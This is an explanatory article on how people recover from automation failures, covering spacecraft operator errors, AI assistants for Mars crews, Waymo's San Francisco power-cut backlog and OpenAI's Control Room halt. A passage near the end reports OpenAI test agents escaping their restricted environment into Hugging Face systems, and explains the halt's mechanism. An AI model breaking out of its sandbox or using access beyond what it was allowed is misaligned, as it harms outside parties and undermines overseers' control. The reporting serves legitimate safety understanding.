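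Inside Science reports that Casner's team recommends extra practice in flight or in simulators, and that some airlines encourage pilots to turn off the autopilot occasionally. Turning it off in clear weather may mostly exercise hand-flying skills, which Casner's pilots had kept. Pilots would benefit more from practising without a map display, or from working out a fault before the computer explains it. A ground team could similarly work out some minor faults from raw telemetry before looking at the software's diagnosis.

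**Better displays** are often recommended, but the evidence for them is mixed. A lecture hosted by NASA recommends transparent automation, whose state and actions operators can see, to preserve situation awareness. Onnasch and colleagues found no benefit from clearer displays, but they had too few experiments to rule one out. The display for checking AI agents saved time without making people meaningfully more accurate. A display that shows only what operators need in normal conditions may also hide the start of an abnormal condition.

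Adjustable automation lets people or the system itself change how much the computer does. It could help most when there is too much work for one person. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a single task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit. However, operators have to know at every moment which tasks are theirs, and they need time to reorient after each change. In the 1996 experiment, people got the task back while everything was working, so it supports handing over work in quiet periods, but it isn't evidence that people will cope well if the computer hands over a task in the middle of an emergency.

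## When the operator's command is the error

Operators who take over from an automated system can do more harm than the original fault. If they can restart a spacecraft's computer, switch off a broken part or change its software, they can also switch off a working part or load a wrong setting. The worst mistakes disable the protection that would have limited the damage. That protection was still working on the TESS telescope in 2026, and the telescope was back in operation within three days. Operators had unknowingly disabled it on Hitomi in 2016 and SOHO in 1998. All three spacecraft ran conventional software, not AI.

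### TESS: panels turned from the Sun

On 15 January 2026, NASA's planet-hunting telescope TESS turned towards a new target, but its solar panels did not rotate to keep facing the Sun. The batteries slowly discharged until the satellite detected low power and entered safe mode, according to NASA's *TESS Status Updates* (2026). It resumed science on 18 January.

That statement does not mention an operator mistake. A NASA spokesperson told The Register that a command from the ground had caused the problem and that no guardrails existed to prevent it, according to Briefly's summary of the article, *NASA confirms TESS temporarily felled by command error*. The mission is now revising its procedures. TESS lost about 2.8 days of a week-long observation of the comet 3I/ATLAS, according to NASA's *TESS special observation of interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS update* (2026).

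The battery protection could act only after the batteries had run down, so it saved the satellite and not the observation.

### Hitomi: correcting a rotation that was not happening

The Japanese space agency JAXA launched the Hitomi X-ray telescope on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the loss to two separate errors. The attitude software started a slow turn, and incorrect thruster settings that people had uploaded a month earlier sped it up into a fast spin.

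Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes and its orientation with star trackers, which are cameras that recognise patterns of stars. Gyroscopes have a bias, meaning they register a slight rotation even when still. The software estimated this bias by comparing the gyroscopes with a star tracker, then subtracted it. After every turn to a new target, the software reset the estimate, which was briefly much too large until star tracker data corrected it. On 26 March the star tracker apparently stopped providing data just after the reset, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software therefore calculated that the motionless satellite was rotating. It used the reaction wheels to counter this rotation, which set the satellite turning.

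The star tracker came back about four minutes later with the correct orientation. However, the software rejected any star tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree, and the estimate had drifted that far after

60 / 21.7 ≈ 2.8 minutes

so it went on rejecting the correct data. A Sun sensor could have exposed the error, but the designers had left it out of this check. Its accurate field of view was narrower than the satellite's normal range of orientations, and they did not want needless safe modes to interrupt observations. They relied on the ground team to watch for rejected star tracker data, but did not communicate the procedure properly. Overseas stations received telemetry with signs of trouble three times that morning. The team had planned those contacts only for measuring the satellite's distance, and did not check its condition.

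After about six hours the wheels reached their limit, and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that should have saved it by using thrusters to turn the panels to the Sun. Instead, the thrusters spun it faster and faster until the panels broke off about half an hour later. JAXA calculated that the panels would break off at about 150 degrees per second, some 25,000 times the speed of the original turn.

A contractor's operator calculated the new thruster settings on 28 February, because Hitomi had just extended a long boom that changed how its mass was distributed. One program produced some of the settings as negative numbers, and the operator had to remove the minus signs before entering them in a second program. The operator had used both programs before but never for this job, and nobody had written a manual.

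A simplified example from JAXA's report shows what the minus signs did. Thrusters 1 and 3 turn the satellite one way, and thrusters 2 and 4 turn it the other way. Suppose the software needs thrusters 2 and 4 to fire for 100 seconds:

| Firing time in seconds | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct settings | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Settings with minus signs | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
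| After the fuel-saving step | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Firing all four thrusters equally does not turn the satellite, so the software saves fuel by subtracting the smallest of the four firing times from all of them. Here the smallest time is −100, and subtracting it makes the opposite pair of thrusters fire. This speeds up the rotation the software is meant to stop, so the software commands more correction.

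Hitomi normally turned with its wheels, so this error could stay hidden for 27 days. A simulation would have revealed it. One of the contractor's operators asked another to run the simulation but did not explain that the new thruster settings needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA then ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had checked them.

### SOHO: switching off the gyroscope that worked

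SOHO, a solar observatory run by NASA and ESA, orbits about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Its operators lost contact with it on 25 June 1998. The joint investigation board found that nothing on the spacecraft had gone wrong before the operators' errors (NASA/ESA, 1998).

SOHO had three gyroscopes for measuring roll, its rotation around the axis that points at the Sun. Safe mode relied on Gyro A to control roll. Gyro B triggered safe mode if the spacecraft rolled too fast, and Gyro C served the main control computer. Gyroscopes wear out, so in February 1997 the operations team altered a command sequence to let it stop Gyro A when it was not in use. The new version lacked the command that allowed the on-board software to restart Gyro A for safe mode. The sequence kept its old name, and nobody outside the team knew about the change. The team first used the new option on 24 June 1998. Events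 then moved quickly (times are in UTC):

1. At 23:16, SOHO entered safe mode because another altered sequence had left Gyro B reading 20 times too high. Gyro A did not restart.
2. The team corrected Gyro B's setting and began to restore normal control, using Gyro A to measure roll. At 02:34 the thrusters began to spin the spacecraft. Gyro B detected this, and SOHO went back into safe mode.
3. Gyro B now showed a roll and Gyro A showed none. The team decided that Gyro B was broken and switched it off at 03:53.
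4. The team tried again. The thrusters spun SOHO up once more, and Gyro B was no longer there to stop them. Safe mode started a third time when the spacecraft tilted too far from the Sun, but by then it was spinning too fast for safe mode to control. Telemetry ended at 04:43.

The thrusters fired because of a bias error much like Hitomi's. A stopped gyroscope reads zero, but the computer still corrected for Gyro A's usual bias, about 2.8 millionths of a radian per second. Over 15 minutes this added up to

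0.0000028 × 900 ≈ 0.0025 radians

or about 0.15 degrees of roll that had not occurred. Gyro A would have read zero however fast SOHO rolled, so firing the thrusters could not make the calculated error go away.

When two gyroscopes disagree, either may be wrong. The board concluded that for more than five hours, the team could have prevented the loss by checking whether Gyro A was spinning. The written procedure required that check. It also required operators to look at the last three sets of readings stored before each safe mode, but the control room they were using could not display them conveniently, a defect reported in 1994. The team had begun the day in a new control centre that could display them, but went back to the old one after the first safe mode. Standard procedure also called for a formal review before anyone declared a key component failed, but nobody convened one.

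### The pressure to resume work

SOHO's safe mode was designed to give operators at least 48 hours to think. They started the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. A similar shortcut in March had set off another safe mode but done no lasting harm, and the board thought this had given the team false confidence.

The people who planned the day share the blame, as they did for the collision at Mir. They had compressed work previously done in separate day shifts into one continuous sequence, with no spare time or extra staff. When the second safe mode began, the manufacturer's engineer was busy with conflicting simulator results and a scientist's request about an instrument. No manager had the spacecraft's safety as a main responsibility. Hitomi's contractor was also overloaded on the day it prepared the thruster settings, partly because the job was not in the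 operational plan.

Staffing problems like these persist. *Human Error Caused a $4.1 Million Mishap at NASA's Deep Space Network* (Rabie, 2026) describes an inquiry into damage to one of the network's largest antennas. Investigators found that operators had been working beyond their usual roles, and also blamed software weaknesses and an undocumented failure.

### What each check can catch

A slip, such as a forgotten minus sign, is the easiest error to catch because a second person who repeats the calculation will probably get a different answer. But the reviewer has to see the actual commands. Anyone who reviewed SOHO's plan saw a list of sequence names, and the altered sequence had a familiar name.

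Simulation before uplink can catch untested changes if it covers the whole plan. A NASA case study (2013) notes that SOHO's simulator was used to verify each change separately, but never all of them together. The team only needed to test the combination it was going to use, not every possible one (ten changes allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024). When NASA did simulate that week's timeline, the results showed problems, and the team went ahead while engineers were still working out why ESA's simulator gave different results.

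Engineers also have to start safe mode in the simulator. The missing restart command on SOHO and the minus signs on Hitomi affected little outside safe mode, so a simulation that never entered it would have revealed neither. The hurried patch to the Odysseus lander had no effect when it failed, but an untested change to safe mode can destroy a spacecraft that would otherwise have survived. JAXA now requires operators to test any setting in a simulator before uplink unless engineers verified it before launch. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* points out that engineers took a similar precaution with the AI-planned drives on Mars by testing the waypoints on a digital copy of the rover.

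The on-board computer can also reject a command. A rule against negative firing times would have blocked Hitomi's settings, and a rule for TESS could have compared the angle of the panels with the charge in the batteries. SOHO would have needed a rule that kept Gyro B on unless Gyro A was spinning. Designers have to think of such rules before an accident, which is harder than writing them afterward.

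With staged execution, operators send one step, check the telemetry and then send the next. This limits the damage from commands that take effect immediately, but it does little to catch a wrong setting that the spacecraft uses only in safe mode, because the telemetry looks normal at every stage. A short test firing while Hitomi was in contact might have revealed that its settings were wrong, though it would have used some fuel and carried some risk.

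None of these checks deals well with a wrong diagnosis. If SOHO's team had run a simulation that assumed Gyro B was broken and Gyro A was working, switching off Gyro B would have looked harmless. A reviewer who accepted the diagnosis would have approved the command too. The team needed evidence from another source, such as the record of thruster firings, which did not fit Gyro A's constant reading of zero. The team had time to look for such evidence because SOHO was still facing the Sun and had power.

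### The unusual commands that saved SOHO

SOHO was silent for six weeks. Its panels received too little sunlight, but the Earth's motion around the Sun would gradually improve the angle. Rescuers had until about mid-November, when the spacecraft would start to drift out of its orbit. On 23 July the Arecibo radio telescope bounced a radar signal off SOHO and found it where engineers had predicted, turning about once a minute. An antenna picked up its carrier signal on 3 August.

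*SOHO's Recovery*, by Vandenbussche, describes how the rescue then depended on commands that would make no sense on a healthy spacecraft. The battery voltage was too low for the charger to stay on, so the team kept resending the command to switch it on for ten hours. Telemetry needed 105 watts, but the batteries could charge only if SOHO used less than 67, so the team kept the transmitter off most of the time. About a quarter of the propellant had frozen, and thawing the tank took 275 hours of heating.

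On 16 September the team slowed the spin in stages, from nearly 7 degrees per second to 0.86, checking the result before going on. It then put SOHO into safe mode without automatic roll control and commanded the roll thrusters directly from the ground. SOHO returned to its normal operating mode on 25 September. The teams began switching the instruments back on in October, and by 5 November all twelve were working. Two gyroscopes had failed, and the third failed in December, so engineers wrote a patch that let the spacecraft fly without any. NASA's *SOHO Re-Certification Board Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998) called for more staff and stronger management before a phased return to routine work.

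### Should a spacecraft be able to reject commands?

If SOHO's computer had been able to reject dangerous commands, it might have kept Gyro B on in June, but it might also have blocked the rescue. A rule against switching off the only working transmitter is usually sensible, but the team had to switch it off to thaw the propellant. A rule requiring at least one working gyroscope would have ended the mission in December.

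A hard limit, which operators cannot override, also depends on the computer having correct data. Hitomi's software had the wrong estimate of which way the satellite was facing. If it had been able to reject any turn away from the Sun, it might have rejected the command that would have turned the solar panels back toward the Sun. Operators can sometimes remove a limit by patching the software, but only if the spacecraft survives long enough for them to write and test the patch.

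Designers can instead let operators override a limit by confirming the command. Confirming gives them a chance to notice a slip and might have saved TESS's observation. It would help less with a wrong diagnosis. SOHO's team believed Gyro B was broken and would probably have confirmed the command. Asking operators for evidence may not be enough either, because most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment had opened every reading that contradicted it. Confirmation by someone outside the recovery team who has no schedule to keep seems more promising. For a very distant spacecraft, operators would have to send the confirmation with the command or wait days for the computer's reply.

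When operators have full authority, the spacecraft executes every valid command. This gives them the most room to improvise a rescue, but it also means that only checks on the ground can catch a mistaken command.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose operators send 1,000 commands that a safety rule would flag. Of these, 800 are mistakes, and 200 are essential to rescues that fail without them. Asking for confirmation makes operators withdraw 60% of the mistakes, but also 5% of the essential commands. The number of spacecraft lost is then:

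| | If 10% of mistakes are fatal | If every mistake is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Full human authority | 80 | 800 |
| Limit with confirmation | 42 | 330 |
| Hard limit | 200 | 200 |

Requiring confirmation works best when most mistakes are survivable; otherwise, a hard limit is better. The choice also depends on how often a rescue needs the forbidden command, so the same policy would not suit every command. No rescue needs a negative firing time, so a hard limit there has no drawback. Switching off the last sensor that can detect a spin is dangerous but occasionally necessary, so it is a good candidate for confirmation by a second person.

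Eurasia Review argues that people should settle a spacecraft's permissions before launch, because nobody can approve each step during a contact gap. That is good advice for foreseeable decisions, but nobody had planned for SOHO's frozen propellant, so there also needs to be a way to make exceptions to the permissions. The SOHO board wanted the agencies to decide in advance who may approve a departure from procedure when something goes wrong. It did not propose taking commands away from operators.

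## Crews far from Earth and AI assistants for operators

A crew travelling to Mars could not wait for anyone on Earth to confirm an urgent command. A signal can take about 20 minutes to travel each way, so a reply could take about 40, and at times there would be no contact at all. NASA expects astronauts on such a mission to take over much of the ground team's work, with help from AI software. Early versions of this software can save people time, but it is much less clear that they can replace a team of engineers when a fault is new.

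### What four astronauts would have to replace

Parisi and colleagues point out that a Mars crew of four would have to do urgent work that more than 80 experts in Mission Control do for the ISS. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, puts the combined console experience of the controllers and engineers at about 660 years. The Mission Evaluation Room, where engineers investigate faults, has over 30 people on console, who account for about 161 of those years.

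The crew would very probably need such expertise at some point. The ISS has averaged 1.7 incidents a year that required urgent diagnosis. A Mars mission would last about three years, so at the same rate the crew would face

3 × 1.7 ≈ 5

such incidents. If they came at random, the chance of avoiding them all would be about 0.6%. A Mars ship would be smaller and newer than the station, so its rate might be lower, but the Apollo missions averaged three significant incidents each and none lasted two weeks. Vera also notes that once a Mars crew had been travelling for three or four weeks, it would need about a year to get home.

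In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (2023), Parisi, Panontin and colleagues worked out how the ISS cooling failure of December 2013 might have gone if it had happened on the way to Mars. The crew would have to make sense of about 30 alarms. Two astronauts would restart the pump, one carrying out the procedure and the other checking, while their crewmates decided which equipment to switch off. If they did not realise that a valve had jammed, they might think the loop was safe while it circulated fluid cold enough to freeze a heat exchanger. Parisi and colleagues warn in *Extreme Problem Solving II* that this could cause a disastrous ammonia leak.

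On the ISS, the ground team took half an hour to see that the loop was still too cold. From a Mars ship, that reading would need another 20 minutes to reach Earth, and even an instant reply would need 20 minutes to come back. The crew would therefore get its first advice about the valve after

30 + 20 + 20 = 70 minutes

The ground team would not command the valve test from Earth, because the cooling system might change before the command arrived. In 2013, engineers also consulted the valve's history and manufacturing data, which were available only on Earth. A ship could carry such records, but someone on board would still need to know which ones mattered.

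### Which questions can wait for Earth

Parisi and colleagues used Apollo and ISS incidents to estimate which jobs would have to move on board as the delay grows.

| Round-trip delay | What the crew has to do without live help |
|---|---|
| Almost none (ISS) | Very little |
| About 3 seconds (Apollo) | Piloting and other work that needs immediate control by hand |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Catching its own mistakes in some procedures |
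| 1 to 5 minutes | Some urgent decisions |
| About 10 minutes or more | Managing the vehicle and responding to urgent faults |

Only the first two rows describe real missions, so the other thresholds are informed guesses.

As communication delays grow, guiding a crew through a procedure is one of the first jobs to become harder for ground controllers. During the Apollo 13 emergency, controllers believed that a failing fuel cell had only 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, and transferring the data alone normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers cut steps from the procedure and read out the shortened version while the astronauts repeated it back and asked questions. If signals had taken 40 minutes to make the round trip, the fuel cell would have run down before the crew heard the first answer.

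People or software on the spot must also watch telemetry and make a first diagnosis. According to Vera, flight controllers consider how soon a fault will take effect, what the next worst outcome would be, whether several alarms have a common cause and what evidence would confirm it. Written procedures can't do all of this for the crew, because they usually cover only one failure at a time.

Engineers on Earth can still analyse the cause of a fault and plan a lasting repair, since neither job needs a live conversation with the crew. An engineer could spend a day studying the cooling valve's records and then send a tested plan, provided the crew had already stopped the damage.

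### Experiments with delayed communication

Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*, reviewed 52 experiments and found only 15 that focused on the effects of delay in settings relevant to spaceflight. In a laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier, teams took longer to repair failures with a delay, mainly when they communicated by voice. But teams without a delay may have made more incorrect repairs. Waiting may encourage people to think before they act, but this helps only if there is enough time to deal with the fault.

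Delay can also stop information from reaching the right person. In HERA, a simulated space habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center, four out of five messages reached their destination without a delay, but only one in five did with a delay of 180 seconds. Crew members also said they ignored outdated messages from mission control.

The evidence from orbit is limited. Researchers had three ISS astronauts and their support teams do ten tasks, four of them with a 50-second communication delay, and mood fell during the delayed tasks, according to I-Connect007. Kintz and Palinkas report in *Communication delays impact behavior and performance aboard the International Space Station* that the astronauts thought the study had too few tasks and too little variety. The delay was also far shorter than a Mars crew would face.

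Diamond, Leon and de León (2025), in *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*, came closer to Mars conditions by using a 20-minute one-way delay in a 21-day simulated mission. Controllers finished every task without a delay but left 16.7% unfinished with it. With the delay, they left 12.5% of routine tasks unfinished, compared with 33.3% of tasks in which something had gone wrong. The study was small and exploratory, so the exact percentages mean little, but delay plausibly does the most harm when people are dealing with a fault.

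Software and practice can reduce the harm from communication delays. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in a mock habitat with delays of up to 300 seconds. Workload generally rose with the delay, but a combination of planning and fault-management tools, new displays and new communication rules lowered it for both crew and controllers. The experiment introduced all of these together, so it can't show how much the AI contributed. Karasinski and colleagues report that controllers' workload kept rising with the delay even when they had the tools.

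In a later study by Mosier and Fischer, crews trained in communication rules rated their exchanges with mission control as highly on days when communication was delayed as on normal days. Untrained crews gave much lower ratings on the delayed days. These ratings are the crews' opinions, and crews can find a conversation effective even if it doesn't lead to the right repair.

### Software that finds and diagnoses faults

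AI software can help operators find anomalies, suggest diagnoses and procedures, or plan actions for people to approve. NASA has worked for years on software that helps find anomalies. Frank describes a system that tracks about 2,500 readings from the Orion capsule and can recognise some 3,500 ways parts might fail. It runs on a laptop and updates once a second. Flight controllers who evaluated it expected it to help them understand failures faster, given enough training.

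For seven months, ISS crews used similar software to help run a water-quality analyser, a job that support teams on the ground normally do. The software monitored 22 readings, could detect 70 faults and planned the analyser's activities. Crew and software together managed the analyser successfully 88% of the time. That is encouraging for a device with a known list of faults, but a ship has thousands of parts that can affect one another.

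Daphne-AT, an assistant from Texas A&M University, monitors life-support readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide, alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range, proposes causes and finds the procedure for dealing with them. Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) had 12 people each handle five anomalies with Daphne-AT and five without. The participants resolved more anomalies in less time with the assistant and had a lower workload. Their overall situation awareness did not change significantly.

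In a test with people more like astronauts, Daphne made no significant difference to how quickly they resolved anomalies, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Eight crews of four, including engineers and pilots, used it during 45-day stays in HERA. Daniel Selva, who led the research, suggests that their training and experience partly explain why the results differed from those in the laboratory, where the participants were graduate students. An assistant may help most with problems its users don't already know how to solve. A Mars crew would face such problems, but the assistant would also lack solutions to some of them.

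Newer assistants use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Knestel (2025) describes NealAI, which looks up documents and data about a group of robots before answering an operator's questions. One ISS crew member tried it while commanding the robots from orbit. The researchers particularly wanted to study its factual errors, because a language model can state false information as fluently as true information.

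### Language-model agents in a simulated satellite

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) went a step further and let language-model agents propose commands. Campanelli and Hiebl (2025), in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, presented the system at the SpaceOps conference in Montreal. They connected three agents to a NASA simulator that combines flight software, ground software and simulated hardware:

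- The telemetry agent checks readings against fixed rules.
- The reporting agent writes short summaries of the satellite's condition.
- The procedure agent answers questions, searches the operating manuals and proposes commands. It can't send a command until the operator clicks "Confirm".

For the demonstration, an operator cut the output of one solar panel to 50%. The battery dropped to 23.5 volts, below its limit of 24, and the telemetry agent raised an alert. When the operator asked for a diagnosis, the procedure agent detected that the solar array's voltage was also low even though the satellite was in sunlight, and concluded that the panels were producing too little power. It found a procedure for saving power and proposed switching off a non-essential device. The operator confirmed, and the battery drained more slowly.

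This shows that the parts can work together, but it is weak evidence about diagnosis because there was only one fault, a simple rule detected it, and the manuals already contained the right response. The agent's published reasoning also includes the phrase "recently simulated panel degradation", information no assistant would have in a real emergency. Campanelli and Hiebl left measurements of success rate, diagnostic accuracy and speed for future work.

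### A lander that checks its own arm

A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would have a limited battery and might be able to contact Earth for only about 40 hours out of every 85, so waiting for approval would use up too much of the mission. Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) built the AI Space Cortex for such places. It can choose where to dig, collect a sample and deal with some faults by itself, and operators can watch its decisions and override them. The team tested it on a robotic arm at JPL.

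A conventional program called MONSID looks for faults in the arm by comparing readings with a model of the hardware, like the Remote Agent's diagnosis module. It checks the angle the controller commanded for each joint against the joint's sensor reading, and the calculated position of the end of the arm against a camera image. The pattern of disagreement can show whether a joint or its sensor is at fault.

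In one test, researchers introduced an error of 0.5235 radians, or 30 degrees, in the wrist joint. MONSID detected the mismatch and the controller stopped the arm. The system then moved the arm through 38 positions while a camera tracked printed markers on the scoop. It estimated the error as 0.57 radians, which was about 2.7 degrees too high but close enough for the arm to deliver its sample. Recalibration took 31 minutes of a 39-minute mission. Accuracy ranged from 90% to 98% over about ten trials. These tests covered only one type of fault, a simulated offset between a joint and its sensor, so they don't show how the system would handle a broken motor or several faults at once.

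In a second test, the language model GPT-4o chose where to dig by rating seven possible sites from a camera image. The arm then pressed a probe into the ground before scooping. The probe sank 6.7 centimetres into one site and less than 2 millimetres into any of the others, so the system dug there. The probe could expose a bad choice because it measured the ground directly, whereas the model had judged softness from a picture. Touma and colleagues describe the model's choices as consistent across repeated trials but did not measure its accuracy statistically. The system also reached GPT-4o over a network, so a real lander would need a model that could run on board.

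### What people checked before Perseverance drove

The AI-planned drives on Mars in December 2025 had more layers of checking. Claude planned the routes from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its own work. According to JPL, engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and hazards along the way.

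The engineers also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. They adjusted the path through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, because images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

The engineers could improve on Claude's route partly because they had better evidence and plenty of time, since a parked rover can wait. They estimate that the AI's help will halve route-planning time, but two successful drives are too few to show how often its plans would contain a dangerous error. The drives support using AI to draft plans that experts then check, though a Mars crew facing an urgent fault might have neither the experts nor the time to do this.

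### When the assistant and the crew see the same bad data

An AI assistant could search every manual on board in seconds, which would give a crew of four far more technical knowledge than they can remember. It could also suggest causes that nobody had considered. But if the crew can't judge these suggestions, the assistant doesn't replace the ground team's expertise. The crew then depends on a second system that can fail, and the same faulty sensor reading may mislead both the assistant and the crew.

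The DLR system has this weakness because its telemetry agent supplies readings to both the procedure agent and the operator's screen. If an upstream error made a healthy battery and solar array both look weak, the procedure agent would recommend saving power, and the operator would see numbers that supported the recommendation. Switching off a non-essential device would do little harm, but the same kind of mistake could lead a crew to shut down working life-support equipment.

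An invented example shows how much shared data can matter. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of its diagnoses wrong, and the crew catches 80% of these errors by checking separate evidence. The share of diagnoses that are wrong and go unnoticed is

10% × 20% = 2%

Now suppose that half of the assistant's errors come from faulty readings that also appear on the crew's screen, and that the crew catches none of those. The share becomes

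5% × 20% + 5% = 6%

so the risk triples even though the assistant is no less accurate. Vera argues that humans and AI succeed and fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. It doesn't help much if both are reasoning correctly from the same wrong number. A more capable model might notice that the number was implausible, but only if something else on board contradicted it.

Independent sensors are the most direct remedy. Dutta (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, describes a planned version of Daphne that would ask for help when telemetry fitted both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. An astronaut would look at the filter, and Daphne would add that observation to its diagnosis. Suppose the two causes are equally likely beforehand, and that a filter looks dirty 90% of the time if it is clogged and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the astronaut sees dirt,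 the probability of a clog rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

The crew can't inspect everything this way, because some parts are outside the ship or sealed inside machinery. Designers can add sensors for those parts, but only before launch. Even MONSID could not tell a fault in the arm's structure from a fault in the measurement of its end position, because nothing else measured the arm's position.

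Showing the evidence behind a suggestion should help people catch some errors, especially if the display shows which sensor each reading came from. It won't eliminate overtrust, as the experiment with students and a simulated space capsule showed. A confidence score is less useful than it looks if the model produces it along with the recommendation. For example, GPT-4o's rating of 8 out of 10 for one digging site came from the same judgement that the probe then had to test.

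Rehearsals could show whether a crew would notice an error shared by the AI assistant and the main display. Trainers could send a false reading to both, leave the true value on a separate gauge, and withhold any answer from Earth for 40 minutes. Parisi and colleagues found that few experiments had combined such a delay with faults as complex and urgent as those on real missions. The Daphne experiments measured how quickly people resolved anomalies, but not how often they would follow the assistant if a faulty sensor gave it false data.

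## Human recovery of AI systems on Earth

Operators on Earth have almost no signal delay and can often send somebody to the machine. Their difficulty is usually the number of machines, since a small team may look after a thousand. Some AI systems also act faster than anyone can read what they are doing. Driverless cars show what happens when too many machines need help at once, and AI agents show how much damage can happen before anyone steps in.

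### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Software drives Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco and can send questions about unclear situations to remote staff, whom Waymo calls fleet response agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests human confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that confirmation requests spiked, causing a backlog, and that late answers in some cases added to the congestion.

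More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo again pointed to the surge in requests and said the surge had also slowed its answers to its hotline for emergency crews. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut. By its own account the surge contributed too, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has for each car. SFCTA's explanation of the delays comes from Waymo, and state agencies, not SFCTA, license robotaxis.

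Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". His assessment seems right but incomplete. Engineers design such cars to request help when uncertain, but the software also determined how often the cars sent requests, so the staffing problem was partly a design problem.

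Faster answers from operators might not have cleared every jam. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. An operator who helps one car at a time may answer it correctly, but the car still can't move if another one is in its way.

### How many operators a fleet needs

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each needs one minute of an operator's time every five hours, or 300 minutes. The average number of busy operators is

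1,000 × 1 / 300 ≈ 3.3

Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes. The number becomes

1,000 × 1 / 10 = 100

The company needs some spare staff even on a quiet day, because requests bunch up by chance. If requests arrive at random and vary in length around an average of one minute, about two-thirds will have to wait when four operators are on duty, and about 15% when six are.

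Ten operators would therefore be plenty on Friday, when they could answer requests almost instantly. During Saturday's power cut, they could answer only ten requests a minute from 1,000 cars, so each car would get an answer once every 100 minutes. It would drive for about nine of those minutes and stand still for the other 91, so about nine-tenths of the fleet would be stuck at any given time.

A power cut confuses self-driving cars all at once. Records from ordinary days give little warning of this, because on those days one car's confusion is almost unrelated to another's.

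A company could keep 100 operators on call, but that is expensive for an event that may happen once a year. It could also have its cars request confirmation less often. Waymo is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, reducing requests to one every 50 minutes would cut the number of busy operators from 100 to 20, but the cars would make more decisions without human confirmation. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. Its figure of 7,000 crossings does not separate those a person approved from those the software handled alone.

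A car can wait much longer for an answer if it has pulled over first. Stopping in a traffic lane is a poor equivalent of safe mode because the car becomes a hazard to traffic behind it. During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. It has since set up a system to rank problems by urgency, so a car blocking an ambulance should no longer wait behind one that is unsure about an empty junction.

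Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, argues that the episode shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. A regulator could start by asking each company to rehearse a surge like the one in the example and publish the waiting times, which would be much more informative than an average ratio of operators to cars.

### A 35-second halt

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in the time a remote operator needs to respond to one car. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their restricted environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layering protections so that if one fails, another can limit the harm or alert people in time to intervene.

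The document also covers a central halt called Control Room, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Every research job gets an identification number from Control Room when it starts.
2. Each time the job wants output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
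3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring program has ordered a stop, the engine refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store that lets the system handle a very large number of these checks. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests. The system covers OpenAI's research, and the company has separate ways to take down the models it offers to customers.

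Like the off switch for the Remote Agent, this halt does not depend on the program it has to stop. OpenAI put it at the inference engines because all research jobs have to go through them. Researchers change their own code constantly, and a bug could disable a halt placed in that code.

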